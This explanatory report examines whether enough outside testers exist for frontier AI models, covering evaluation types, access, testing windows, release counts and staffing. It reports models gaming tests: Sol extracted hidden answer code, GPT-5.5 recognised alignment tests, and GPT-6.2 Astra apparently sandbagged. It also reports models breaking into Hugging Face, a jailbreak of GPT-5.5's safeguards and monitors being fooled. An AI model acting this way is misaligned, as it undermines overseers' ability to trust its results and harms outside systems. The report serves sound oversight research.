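# Are There Enough Outside Testers for Frontier AI Models?

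## What does outside testing of an AI model involve, and what limits how much can be done?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available when it comes out. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build such models, as do a few other companies. The broad ability that makes a model useful for writing software or explaining biology may also let it help someone break into a computer network or make a pathogen, so companies test their models for such dangers before release. Often outsiders test them too. An external evaluator is an organisation, private or public, that tests a model it did not develop and reports its own conclusions. The practice is young. The list of evaluations in METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* begins in March 2023, with OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. (METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat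 Research, is a private research organisation that measures how much AI models can do on their own.)

The cutoff for calling a model "frontier" is a convention. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes models whose performance on a broad set of general benchmarks is no more than a year behind the best, so a model drops out of the category as it ages.

Brundage and colleagues give two main reasons for involving outsiders. Developers cannot foresee every risk in what they build, and a team that has worked together for months may stop voicing its doubts. Developers also have a conflict of interest, because the company that decides whether a model is too risky to release also wants to sell it. Governments have a further reason to test models, because some threats involve classified knowledge that state testers may hold and companies usually do not. Outside tests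 still do not certify that a model is safe. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) thought the science was too immature for that in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before February 2025.

Testing a model before release means the results can still change the decision to release it. After release, anyone can test a model without permission, as METR did with several models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba, which develops Qwen. But Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the public version comes with filters that can hide what the model is able to do, and that usage caps may stop a tester from collecting enough data. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, thinks release is the wrong dividing line, since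 a capable model with bad aims could do harm during training or internal tests. Axios reported his view in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* in July 2026, a week after news that OpenAI's models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a safety test.

### Tests of a model and checks on a company

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something harmful. UK AISI has used several methods: question sets that software grades automatically, tasks in which the model must find a "flag" hidden in a target computer system, long sessions in which specialists probe the model by hand, and studies that compare people using the model with people using ordinary internet search. Automated tests are cheap and cover a wide range. Methods that rely on people are more realistic but take much longer and cover less.

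A propensity evaluation tests whether a model tends to behave harmfully when it is able to. Apollo Research ran one on GPT-5.5 to look for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, by setting up a situation in which high scores might lead the developer to remove some of the model's knowledge or block its release. The model still answered almost everything correctly, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). However, in 52% of these samples its reasoning traces (the intermediate text it generates before answering) contained moderate or stronger signs that it had recognised an alignment test, versus 0% in the comparison runs. The high score is therefore weaker evidence than it seems of what the model would do outside a test.

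Safeguard testing targets the filters, monitors and trained refusals around a model. UK AISI's specialists found a single attack pattern that got GPT-5.5 to produce forbidden hacking content across the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied.

Evaluations of capability, propensity and safeguards each test one version of a model with particular tools and filters, and may need to be repeated after the model is released. UK AISI listed new tools, a longer context window and newly discovered ways around safeguards as reasons to retest a released model.

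An audit checks a company's claims and practices against a standard, and may or may not include testing a model. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine information security, how the company uses models internally, and how managers make safety decisions, because a model can cause harm without ever reaching a customer. They place the best current outside assessments at only the first of four levels of assurance, and consider the top two levels not yet feasible. METR has declined to call its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude audits. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes them as informal pilots or research collaborations, done under confidentiality agreements and without the access that a proper evaluation needs.

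Some work falls between testing a model and auditing a company. METR (2026) reviewed one section of Anthropic's risk report, on the danger of models automating research, which covered Claude Opus 4.6 and every less capable Anthropic model together. METR also announced periodic assessments of each company "as an entity" in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025). The distinction between tests and audits affects how many testers are needed. Demand for model tests grows with the number of releases, while demand for audits grows mostly with the number of companies, though Brundage and colleagues would also have a major release trigger a new review.

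Developers sort outside work in another way, by what it adds to their own. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI developers, distinguishes three functions in Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025):

- Confirmation: outsiders check the developer's own assessment. They may re-run its tests, review whether the tests measure the right thing, or trace the argument from results to the decision to release.
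- Robustness: outsiders probe the model with methods of their own choosing, or attack its safeguards as a criminal might.
- Supplementation: outsiders lend the developer expertise or extra hands for its internal assessment.

OpenAI chose confirmation for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. Its staff had trained the model further to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Few organisations outside the large AI companies have the equipment to repeat that training, so OpenAI asked outsiders to review the methods and results over several weeks, and changed its procedure after their comments. For GPT-5, OpenAI did something closer to supplementation by having biology specialists try their own scenarios on a version that refuses nothing and score how much it would help a novice.

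The Forum says supplementation is more about designing specialised tests or adding capacity at busy times than about evaluating safety claims. A biologist on such a project may do excellent work without producing an independent conclusion for the public, and she is then unavailable to evaluators who would produce one.

### One engagement, from contract to report

Outside testers usually begin by signing a non-disclosure agreement, as METR (2026) did when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. The contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) require testers to keep unreleased models, their outputs and the contract terms confidential, and to get written approval before publishing. OpenAI offers to pay every tester, whatever the result. METR declines payment but accepts free use of the models.

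The two sides then agree on which risk to examine and what the result should support. A test meant to find the most a model can do needs a different set-up from one meant to compare two models fairly. UK AISI did much of this work before it had the model. Its staff designed and reviewed the experiments and drafted the form of the report, so that they could spend the days of access on testing.

Testers also need access to the model. For Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version (apparently one without the usual restrictions), the raw reasoning text, a guide to running the model in OpenAI's coding software, and written answers to questions about risk. Charnock and colleagues class this kind of arrangement as black-box access, because the tester sees the model's output but not its internal workings. Grey-box access adds some of the internals or lets testers train the model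 further on their own data, and white-box access opens up everything. Deeper access lets testers find hidden behaviour that questions alone miss, but it also exposes more of the developer's secrets.

Testers have to protect those secrets. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes how the organisation gives each unreleased model an animal codename and restricts its outputs to the researchers on that evaluation. This is sensible, but it probably makes it harder to move colleagues onto an evaluation that is running late.

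The testing window is the time between a tester's first access to a model and the model's release. Charnock and colleagues found that Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Much of that time goes on elicitation, which means using prompts, tools and fine-tuning (extra training on selected examples) to bring out the most a model can do. Elicitation can change test results a great deal. OpenAI notes that in one set of UK AISI hacking tests, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small units of text that a model processes) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising when the model reached the higher limit. A poor result may therefore mean either that the model is weak or that the testers didn't put enough effort into elicitation.

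Testing can proceed in stages. UK AISI piloted a scheme that starts with a few days of automated tests. It moves on to manual testing, and then to several weeks of expert probing, only if the earlier results look worrying. Its designers did not know how often a quick early test would miss a danger that the later ones would catch.

Analysis can be the hardest part, as it was with Sol. METR was estimating the model's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. Sol often exploited bugs in the test environment or used forbidden shortcuts, in one case by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calls this cheating, and the estimate depended almost entirely on how to score it:

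| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | beyond the tasks' reliable range |

METR considered none of these figures robust. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI, Sol's developer, had supplied.

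OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's text before publication. METR understood informally that these teams would check only for confidential material, and METR changed no conclusions. But it told readers that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, and warned them not to mistake its work for formal oversight. In its earlier review of the gpt-oss methods, METR (2025) made one material edit at OpenAI's request, removing a comparison with an unpublished draft.

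The finished report usually appears on the tester's website, with a summary in the system card, the document a developer publishes about a new model. METR said that if later models misbehave less, no engagement of this kind could establish whether they have improved or have become better at evading the company's monitoring. Establishing that would take deep access to internal systems, which is part of the case for embedded evaluators, who work inside an AI company with access close to an employee's.

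### The input that runs out first

Testing capacity is the number of evaluations of a stated depth that the available testers can complete in a given time. Each evaluation uses people, time, access, computing and test material. If one evaluation needs an amount *a* of an input and the testers have *X*, that input allows *X*/*a* evaluations. The input that allows the fewest evaluations is the limiting input, and it sets the capacity.

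The figures below cover a twelve-week quarter at an invented organisation that tests whether AI models help with biological weapons. It employs one virologist. A staff-week is one person's work for one week.

| Input | Needed per evaluation | Available | Evaluations allowed | After doubling the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 6 staff-weeks | 60 staff-weeks | 10 | 20 |
| Computing | $40,000 | $400,000 | 10 | 20 |
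| Virologist | 3 staff-weeks | 12 staff-weeks | 4 | 4 |

The organisation has one virologist and can complete four evaluations. If a donor doubled its budget, it could hire more engineers and buy more computing, but it could still complete only four, because no second virologist with the right skills is looking for a job. With a second virologist, it could complete eight on the old budget. A third would raise that only to ten, because engineers and computing would then be the limit.

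Time can limit testing in the same way. Suppose a developer grants five working days of access, and the virologist plans several five-day rounds, each building on the answers from the last. There is time for only one round, even if the budget doubles. A second round would require another week of access.

Some testers told Axios that they now get days with a model where they used to get weeks, and that they often share a single connection with a usage cap. It isn't clear that more money would fix either problem, because companies grant access voluntarily. Former METR researcher Lawrence Chan told Axios that testers therefore have to stay on good terms with them. The developer's own staff must also arrange secure access and supervise it, so their time may be the limiting factor. The Frontier Model Forum reported in August 2025 that people who combine skill in elicitation with deep knowledge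 of a field such as biology "remain scarce".

In other cases, testers lack money. The testing company EquiStamp was asked for a harder hacking benchmark built on software flaws that nobody has made public. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that a single such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. With Sol, by contrast, METR lacked good test material. More computing would have let METR run the same tasks more times, with the same doubt about how to score them.

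The smallest-ratio rule is too rigid over longer periods, because testers can replace one input with another. An expert can write a marking guide that software uses months later to grade thousands of answers, and a well-funded organisation can train specialists it cannot hire. Testers can do little of this during a two-week testing window.

Testers who lack resources can also keep up the number of evaluations by making each one shallower. Charnock and colleagues argue that with three weeks or less, evaluators can often find only the obvious vulnerabilities, and usually have no time to design new methods or repeat tests that failed. The number of published reports can therefore hold steady while testing capacity falls, if the reports become shallower.

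## How many frontier models are released, and how many do outside testers examine?

The number of frontier releases in a year depends on how you count them. One method counts each model that sets a new record on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research organisation Epoch AI calculates for each model from many benchmarks (more than fifty, according to Globaia). Nine models set a record between 5 February and 3 September 2026, or about one every four weeks. At that pace, a full year would bring about 15.

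GPT-4 led the index for about a year, until February 2024. The lead then changed 17 times by roughly July 2026, when Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced the finding, and leaders held it for a median of about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. At that rate, there would be about seven new leaders a year. 2025 probably had fewer, perhaps five or six, because OpenAI's o1 took the lead in December 2024 and held it for just over three months.

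Small differences in score can decide whether a model counts as a frontier model. Epoch AI gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, a score of 154, with an uncertainty range of 151.5 to 158.4. It scored GPT-5.2 Pro, released three weeks later, between 152 and 153, which is within Gemini's range but did not set a record. A tester worried about dangerous capabilities would have had as much reason to examine one as the other.

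A wider rule takes every flagship release from seven companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. For 2025 that gives about 21, with five each from OpenAI and Anthropic, three each from xAI and DeepSeek, two each from Google and Mistral, and Meta's Llama 4. Someone stricter or looser about minor updates could move the total by several. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic alone had released at least eleven by 17 November:

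- OpenAI: GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.
- Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.6, 4.8 and 5.5, Claude Mythos Preview, and Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2.

If the other five companies released only two flagships each, the total would match 2025 with six weeks of the year left.

Each numbered Fable release also has a counterpart called Mythos, which this count leaves out. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) explains that the two 5.2 versions run on the same underlying model. Fable blocks high-risk requests about hacking and biology, while organisations that Anthropic has vetted can use Mythos without those blocks. Someone measuring dangerous capabilities needs to test only one version. Safeguard testing is harder to reduce, because when Fable 5.2 blocks a request, an earlier Opus model answers it, and a thorough tester would have to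 examine those answers too.

GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, by contrast, are different models that OpenAI launched together. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes Astra as the frontier model and Sol as the efficient one for everyday work. Sol therefore would not count as a flagship, although it came within half a point of Astra on one coding benchmark.

The flagship label can also mislead about risk. Anthropic describes Fable and Mythos as its most powerful models and recommends Opus 5.5 for everyday tasks. But Mediasat's figures imply that Opus 5.5 found about 4% more software vulnerabilities in Anthropic's test than Mythos 5.1, which had come out three weeks earlier. Leaving out Opus 5.5 as a lesser model would have excluded the one that did better on that test.

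The broadest count would include everything for which a company publishes a safety document. In autumn 2026, OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page listed eight recent documents, including ones for an image generator, an image classifier, and two updates to the small model GPT-6 Luna. Few of these releases need a test of whether the model can help make a pathogen, but GPT-6 Cyber, also on the list, may well need a hacking test.

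| Counting rule | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New record on Epoch's index | perhaps 5 or 6 | 9 between 5 February and 3 September |
| Flagships from seven companies | about 21 | at least 11 from OpenAI and Anthropic alone by 17 November |
| Every safety card or update | not counted | 8 on OpenAI's page in autumn |

The record rule is useful for judging whether testers can keep up with the world's most capable model. The flagship rule is closer to what companies and governments mean by "every major release", and it gives testers roughly twice as much work or more.

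Neither rule counts the different versions of a release that testers examine. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, examined two ordinary or specially unlocked versions of GPT-6 Astra and two with safeguards, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

### Who examined ten of the 2026 releases

Developers name many of their outside testers in system cards. OpenAI credits SecureBio with testing GPT-6 Astra on biology and Irregular, a cybersecurity testing company, with testing it on hacking. UK AISI examined monitorability, or how well people can detect what a model is doing by reading its reasoning. Gray Swan tested for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. Testers sometimes also publish their own accounts. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges in one hacking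 suite, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Anthropic's summaries are less detailed. In its card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that METR's external testing was consistent with its own conclusion that the model remained well below Anthropic's engineers at automated AI research. Anthropic used similar words for version 5.1, and neither passage gives METR's scores. In its April card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave the testing company Andon Labs its own section and put the rest under "Other external testing". *Anthropic lansează Claude Fable 5.2* (Moise, 2026) reports that external evaluators tested version 5.2 before launch, but does not name them.

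SecureBio is more exact about timing. It had two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, and its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* covers a launch candidate. Other results reach the public late. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports GPT-6 Astra's performance on UK AISI's hardest hacking test alongside the results for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Mythos Preview had solved an easier UK AISI test in April, according to Fakti's *OpenAI model solves Britain’s toughest cyber test*.

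OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of the system card, the commentator thezvi lists two organisations that tested the model in biology and two that tested it in hacking.

The ten releases below all come from OpenAI and Anthropic, the only companies whose models METR reported on in 2026. The entries are minimums, so a dash does not mean that nobody tested the model.

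| Release in 2026 | Biology | Hacking | AI research and autonomy | Other or unspecified | Timing and gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | – | METR (documents only) | – | METR reviewed part of Anthropic's risk report |
| Claude Mythos Preview | – | UK AISI | – | Andon Labs (behaviour) | Andon Labs before release; timing of the hacking test unclear |
| GPT-5.5 | SecureBio | – | – | Apollo Research (sandbagging), UK AISI (safeguards) | Biology before release; timing of the rest unclear |
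| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | – | – | METR | – | Before release; Anthropic summarises METR's view without scores |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | SecureBio | Irregular, UK AISI | METR | – | Biology and autonomy before release; timing of hacking tests unclear |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | – | – | METR | – | Before release; again no scores in Anthropic's summary |
| GPT-6 Astra | SecureBio | Irregular, UK AISI | – | UK AISI (monitorability), Gray Swan (prompt injection) | Before release, but UK AISI's hacking results came out afterwards |
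| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | – | METR | – | METR's report carries the date of release |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | – | – | – | Unnamed evaluators | Before release; Moise gives neither names nor risk areas |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | SecureBio, Sequitur Research | Irregular, UK AISI | – | – | Results in the launch card; thezvi names no outsider on AI self-improvement |

At least one outsider examined each of the ten releases in the table, if METR's review of documents counts for Opus 4.6. But the table includes only releases with a traceable tester, so this is weak evidence of broad coverage. Named outsiders tested only four of the ten in biology, four in hacking, and four in AI research and autonomy. Only GPT-5.6 Sol has a named tester in all three areas. Its hacking scores appear in later comparisons with Astra, so those tests may have taken place after its launch.

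Actual coverage is probably better than the release counts suggest, because government testers do a lot of work that is never listed under a particular model. By September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had been evaluating OpenAI's models in hacking, chemistry and biology for over a year. OpenAI also described UK AISI's attacks on its biology safeguards as an ongoing collaboration, and did not tie them to any one launch. Such work may protect the public as well as a pre-release test does, but it is hard to count by release.

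Even when a tester is named for an area, it may have covered only part of it. UK AISI ran four non-agentic evaluations of Astra's monitorability but could not complete the agentic ones, in which the model carries out a long task with tools. It found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, such as much greater control over what it writes in its reasoning. But it did not directly test whether Astra evades monitors, and it made no claim about the model's overall monitorability. The institute attributed the limited depth of its analysis to limited testing time.

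A second tester in the same area can get different results, so a single assessment can give a misleadingly clear answer. According to thezvi, OpenAI's own biology tests of GPT-6.2 Astra showed little progress since GPT-6 Astra, while Sequitur Research found large improvements and SecureBio found a mix of gains and losses. He suspects that the model recognised some of the tests and deliberately underperformed, but differences between the tests could also explain the results.

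The most worrying dash in the table is the one for GPT-6.2 Astra, in the last row. It is the first model OpenAI has released that meets the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, roughly the ability to speed up the development of further AI. thezvi describes five tests behind that classification, all apparently run by OpenAI. METR specialises in this area but had published no report on the model three days after launch. It may have tested the model without publishing, as it has done before.

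"External testing" can also mean very different amounts of work. In 2024, AI Lab Watch's *AI companies aren’t really using external evaluators* distinguished red-teaming from model evaluation. In red-teaming, several specialists each spend perhaps ten hours trying to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model. In an evaluation, a team skilled at elicitation runs a partly automated set of tests that may have taken 10,000 hours to develop. Other outside reviewers examine only the documents that companies publish. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compares Anthropic's card for Fable 5 with earlier cards and with those of OpenAI and Google. It assesses how transparent and checkable the documents are but does not test what the model can do.

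The same 2024 post found only one recent case of a developer giving an outside evaluator access before release. Google DeepMind had shared a model with UK AISI, leaving its safety training in place. Outside testing has grown a great deal since then, and the main question now is how many risk areas testers can cover during their access, rather than whether they get access at all.

### What METR's list of reports does and doesn't measure

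METR published fewer model evaluation reports in 2026 than in 2025, which could suggest a shortage of testers. As of 20 November 2026, it had listed one report for 2023, three for 2024, nine for 2025 and two for 2026, on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. An earlier copy of the list, *Evaluation reports*, from 2 May 2026, had no entries for 2026. METR published no new reports for seven months, between 19 November 2025 and 26 June 2026. Anthropic released Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview and Fable 5 during that period.

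The natural explanation is that the releases came too fast, but the mix of reports suggests there was also another cause. METR produced six of its nine 2025 reports in partnership with developers and the other three, on models from DeepSeek and Qwen, without any company's involvement. Both 2026 reports were partnerships. A developer can prevent a partnership report by withholding access or granting it too late, but it cannot prevent METR from testing a model that is already public. The lack of independent reports in 2026 must therefore come from METR's own staffing or priorities.

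METR's priorities had changed. It had announced its company-wide assessments in November 2025, before the gap in its reports. The first round began in February 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and non-public information about how the company used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company and then published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). A second round ran from August to October.

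This work included companies that the older reports had missed. None of the fifteen model reports on METR's list covers a model from Google or Meta. The exercises could also let testers examine models earlier, since an internal model may be months from release or may never come out.

The list also leaves out some of METR's model testing. Anthropic credits METR with tests of Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, but METR didn't publish a report on either. It therefore tested at least four of the 2026 releases and reported on two. METR also adds models to its public chart of time horizons without writing a full report on each.

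So the fall from nine reports to two mostly reflects a change in what METR does, not a proportional loss of capacity. But that doesn't rule out a shortage, because with enough people METR could have run the company-wide exercises and kept up the model reports. When it announced the new work, METR was looking for money and thought each of its main lines of work could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026. With limited money, it seems to have chosen the work it considered more informative about the danger from AI used inside the companies.

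The public cannot easily learn from a report on OpenAI as a whole whether GPT-6.2 Astra in particular is dangerous, especially if the assessment ended before the model came out.

### Chinese and open-weight models

Under the record rule, no Chinese model counts as frontier, because every leader of Epoch's index since 2023 has been American. The one-year cutoff that Brundage and colleagues use would usually include the best Chinese models, which Epoch AI estimates have trailed American models by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months.

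Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have lagged the best closed models by an average of four months. The average gap on the index was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Outside evaluators generally first get access to open-weight models when the public does. OpenAI's gpt-oss was a partial exception, because outsiders reviewed the company's methods before it released the weights. Late access has some advantages, since testers with the weights can study the model's internals, train it further, and work without a deadline. But if a tester discovers after release that a model gives serious help with a pathogen, the developer cannot take back the copies people have already downloaded.

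METR published three independent reports, on DeepSeek-V3 in February 2025, DeepSeek-R1 in March, and further DeepSeek and Qwen models in June. It published no others in the following 17 months. Testers also examine some open models without publishing separate reports on them. SecureBio, for instance, compared GPT-5.5 with leading open-weight models on its biology tests.

Tests of closed models give some warning of what open ones will soon be able to do. Mathur reports that in UK AISI's hardest simulated attack on a company network, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A set-up error had given the models more access to internal systems than the researchers intended. According to Fakti, UK AISI thinks open-weight models may have comparable hacking abilities in 2027.

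That forecast gives defenders time to prepare, but it can't replace a test of the open model itself. Epoch's lag is an average over many benchmarks, so a particular model could be a year behind in biology and almost level in hacking. UK AISI also ran its test without the safeguards that protect the public versions of Astra. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, so the relevant test of such a model is one without safeguards.

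## How much staff, time and computing does one evaluation take?

Outside testers usually publish their methods and results but not how much staff, time and computing they used. None of the six engagements in the table below has a full public account of all three. The clearest labour figure is for a narrow job. METR says one of its employees spent three weeks attacking some of the software that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, which is three staff-weeks if the work was full-time.

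| Engagement | Staff | Calendar time | Computing | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR: GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | No public figure | No public figure | No public figure | Two versions of the model, raw reasoning, written answers |
| METR: Frontier Risk Report on four companies (May 2026) | No public total | February to March; published 19 May | No public figure | Internal models and non-public information |
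| METR: attack on Anthropic's monitoring (March 2026) | 3 staff-weeks | 3 weeks | No public figure | Internal systems, from inside the company |
| METR: AI research acceleration at Anthropic (November 2026) | No public total | 12 August to 29 October; published 5 November | No public figure | Internal data and about 15 interviews |
| METR: one section of Anthropic's February risk report (May 2026) | No public figure | Published 8 May; working time not public | Probably little | Company documents |
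| UK AISI: simulated network attack by GPT-6.2 Astra (2026) | No public figure | No public figure | 12 runs; tokens not public | A version without the public safeguards |

Computing costs may stay hidden because developers sometimes supply the tokens, which can leave the tester with no bill to publish. METR is funded by donations, but according to its *Featured Research*, companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens.

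### What the larger engagements took

METR listed what OpenAI supplied for the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not say when access began, how many people worked on the evaluation or how many tokens they used. Even with those figures, the resources used for this evaluation would be hard to separate from those used for earlier work, because OpenAI sent updated answers to a questionnaire that METR had written for its Frontier Risk Report, and METR ran Sol on a task suite it had published in January. A new organisation attempting the same evaluation would first have to build the tasks and write the questions.

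The Frontier Risk Report took much more work. METR used four of its own benchmarks, two from elsewhere, and eight open-ended challenges that ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). It also measured how models performed without written reasoning and collected incidents that the companies had reported privately. Further evidence came from the three weeks of attacks on Anthropic's monitoring, in which METR's employee played a misbehaving model and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort.

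METR began that assessment in February and published it on 19 May, 11 to 15 weeks later. It worked on the four companies during the same period and could reuse its tests, so a report on one company would probably have taken much more than a quarter of the effort.

METR's study of how much Anthropic's use of AI was speeding up its development of further AI is the best documented of the large engagements. METR worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and published a week later. Anthropic supplied data for about 11 weeks, the figure given in news reports, but the comparison goes back to March 2024. The whole process, including preparation, took longer than the study itself, since Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that it had begun "earlier in the year", in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly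 Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

METR's team conducted about 15 interviews, examined data on training, computing and unreleased models, and wrote a report of roughly 100 pages. Nobody has published the size of the team. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, as referring only to "some of my colleagues". Two people working full time for 11 weeks would come to 22 staff-weeks, and five to 55.

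METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It also found no significant bottlenecks that might slow progress over the next year. But its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it was still not confident at the end. If Anthropic had given METR one week instead of 11, METR might well have published a view that it later abandoned.

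A document review takes fewer resources and can still find weak arguments. In May, METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and judged that one section did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the section relied on a small staff survey with coarse questions. METR could find that weakness by reading the report, but it needed Anthropic's internal data to estimate the speed-up itself. During the later study, METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and found that the public one understated the acceleration overall, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

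Eleven weeks of access was not enough to determine how much of the speed-up came from AI. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. A controlled experiment in which the same researchers work with and without AI would be a better method. METR thinks it would be extremely informative but hard to organise, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*.

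The public record of UK AISI's network-attack test has more detail on computing than on labour. The institute ran GPT-6.2 Astra 12 times. In an earlier set of hacking tests, it allowed up to 100 million tokens. If each of the 12 runs had used that many, the total would have been 1.2 billion tokens for one model on one test. Staff also had to build and check the simulated company network, which did not work entirely as intended. No figure for that labour is public.

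### Shorter windows and shared connections

Charnock and colleagues found that testing windows ranged from less than a week to more than 20 business days. Twenty business days is about the minimum in the EU's Code of Practice. Some testers got no access before release.

Testers have complained about short evaluation windows for some time. In April 2025, METR said it had evaluated OpenAI's o3 in a relatively short time, with only simple software around the model, and that it expected more elicitation to raise the scores. By July 2026, some testers were telling Axios that they had days to do evaluations when they used to have weeks. These testers were anonymous, and Axios didn't say how many there were, so their accounts are evidence that windows have shrunk but don't show how widespread the problem is. METR's 11-week study at Anthropic doesn't contradict them, because it wasn't tied to the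 launch of a particular model.

The testers also told Axios that several of them often share one connection with a cap on its use. Suppose four testers share a connection that carries one million tokens a minute, so that each gets 250,000. One of them wants to run 20 hacking tasks ten times each. If every attempt uses its full allowance and the connection runs day and night, the work takes this long:

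| Allowance per attempt | Total tokens | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million tokens | 2 billion | 5.6 days |
| 100 million tokens | 20 billion | 55.6 days |

These numbers are invented, except for the two allowances, which UK AISI compared. With the smaller allowance, the tester can only just finish in a week. The larger one would probably give a better picture of what the model can do, but the tester could complete only about an eighth of the runs in that time. More staff would not help, and more money would help only if the developer was willing to sell a faster connection.

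### The price of test material

Testers also need problems that the model hasn't seen. A test built on published software flaws partly measures memory, because the model may have read about them during training. So EquiStamp, the company asked to build a harder hacking benchmark, would need flaws that nobody has made public. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that these cost $50,000 to $100,000 each. At that price, the flaws for a ten-problem benchmark would cost $500,000 to $1 million, not including the cost of writing the tests.

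Such a purchase may not stay useful for long, because if someone else discovers and publishes one of the flaws, later models can learn about it and the tester has to buy another. The cost per evaluation depends on how many models the tester can examine before that happens. A $1 million set costs $100,000 per model if it can be used on ten models, but $500,000 per model if it can be used on only two.

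One frontier AI company dismissed Canal's concern and told him that its model could find new flaws on the open internet by itself. That would save money, but it would also risk a skilled hacking model breaking into other people's systems, as OpenAI's models had done to Hugging Face during a safety test that same month.

Hacking tests can also become too easy. Cisco told Axios that it had built a new internal benchmark for its security models because it had no better way to measure them. Its chief AI scientist, Amin Karbasi, suspected that companies might be training on the existing tests. Testers learn little from a near-perfect score, whether the model has improved or was trained on the test, so somebody has to pay for a harder test.

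### Why better models cost more to test

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, depends on knowing how long people take to do the same tasks as the models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) timed people with relevant expertise and estimated a horizon of about 50 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A year later, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. METR would now have to pay for about 14 times as many hours to time one person on one task at the limit of the model's ability.

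METR measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its Time Horizon 1.1 suite, and estimated the rest. It created this suite in January 2026 by adding longer tasks to the previous version and removing flawed ones, according to *METR Time Horizons*.

Timing one person on each of the other 26 tasks would take at least 208 hours, or about five staff-weeks. If the tasks took 40 hours on average and METR wanted three people on each, it would need 3,120 hours, or 78 staff-weeks. It would also have to find skilled people willing to spend a week on a test problem, and pay for failed attempts.

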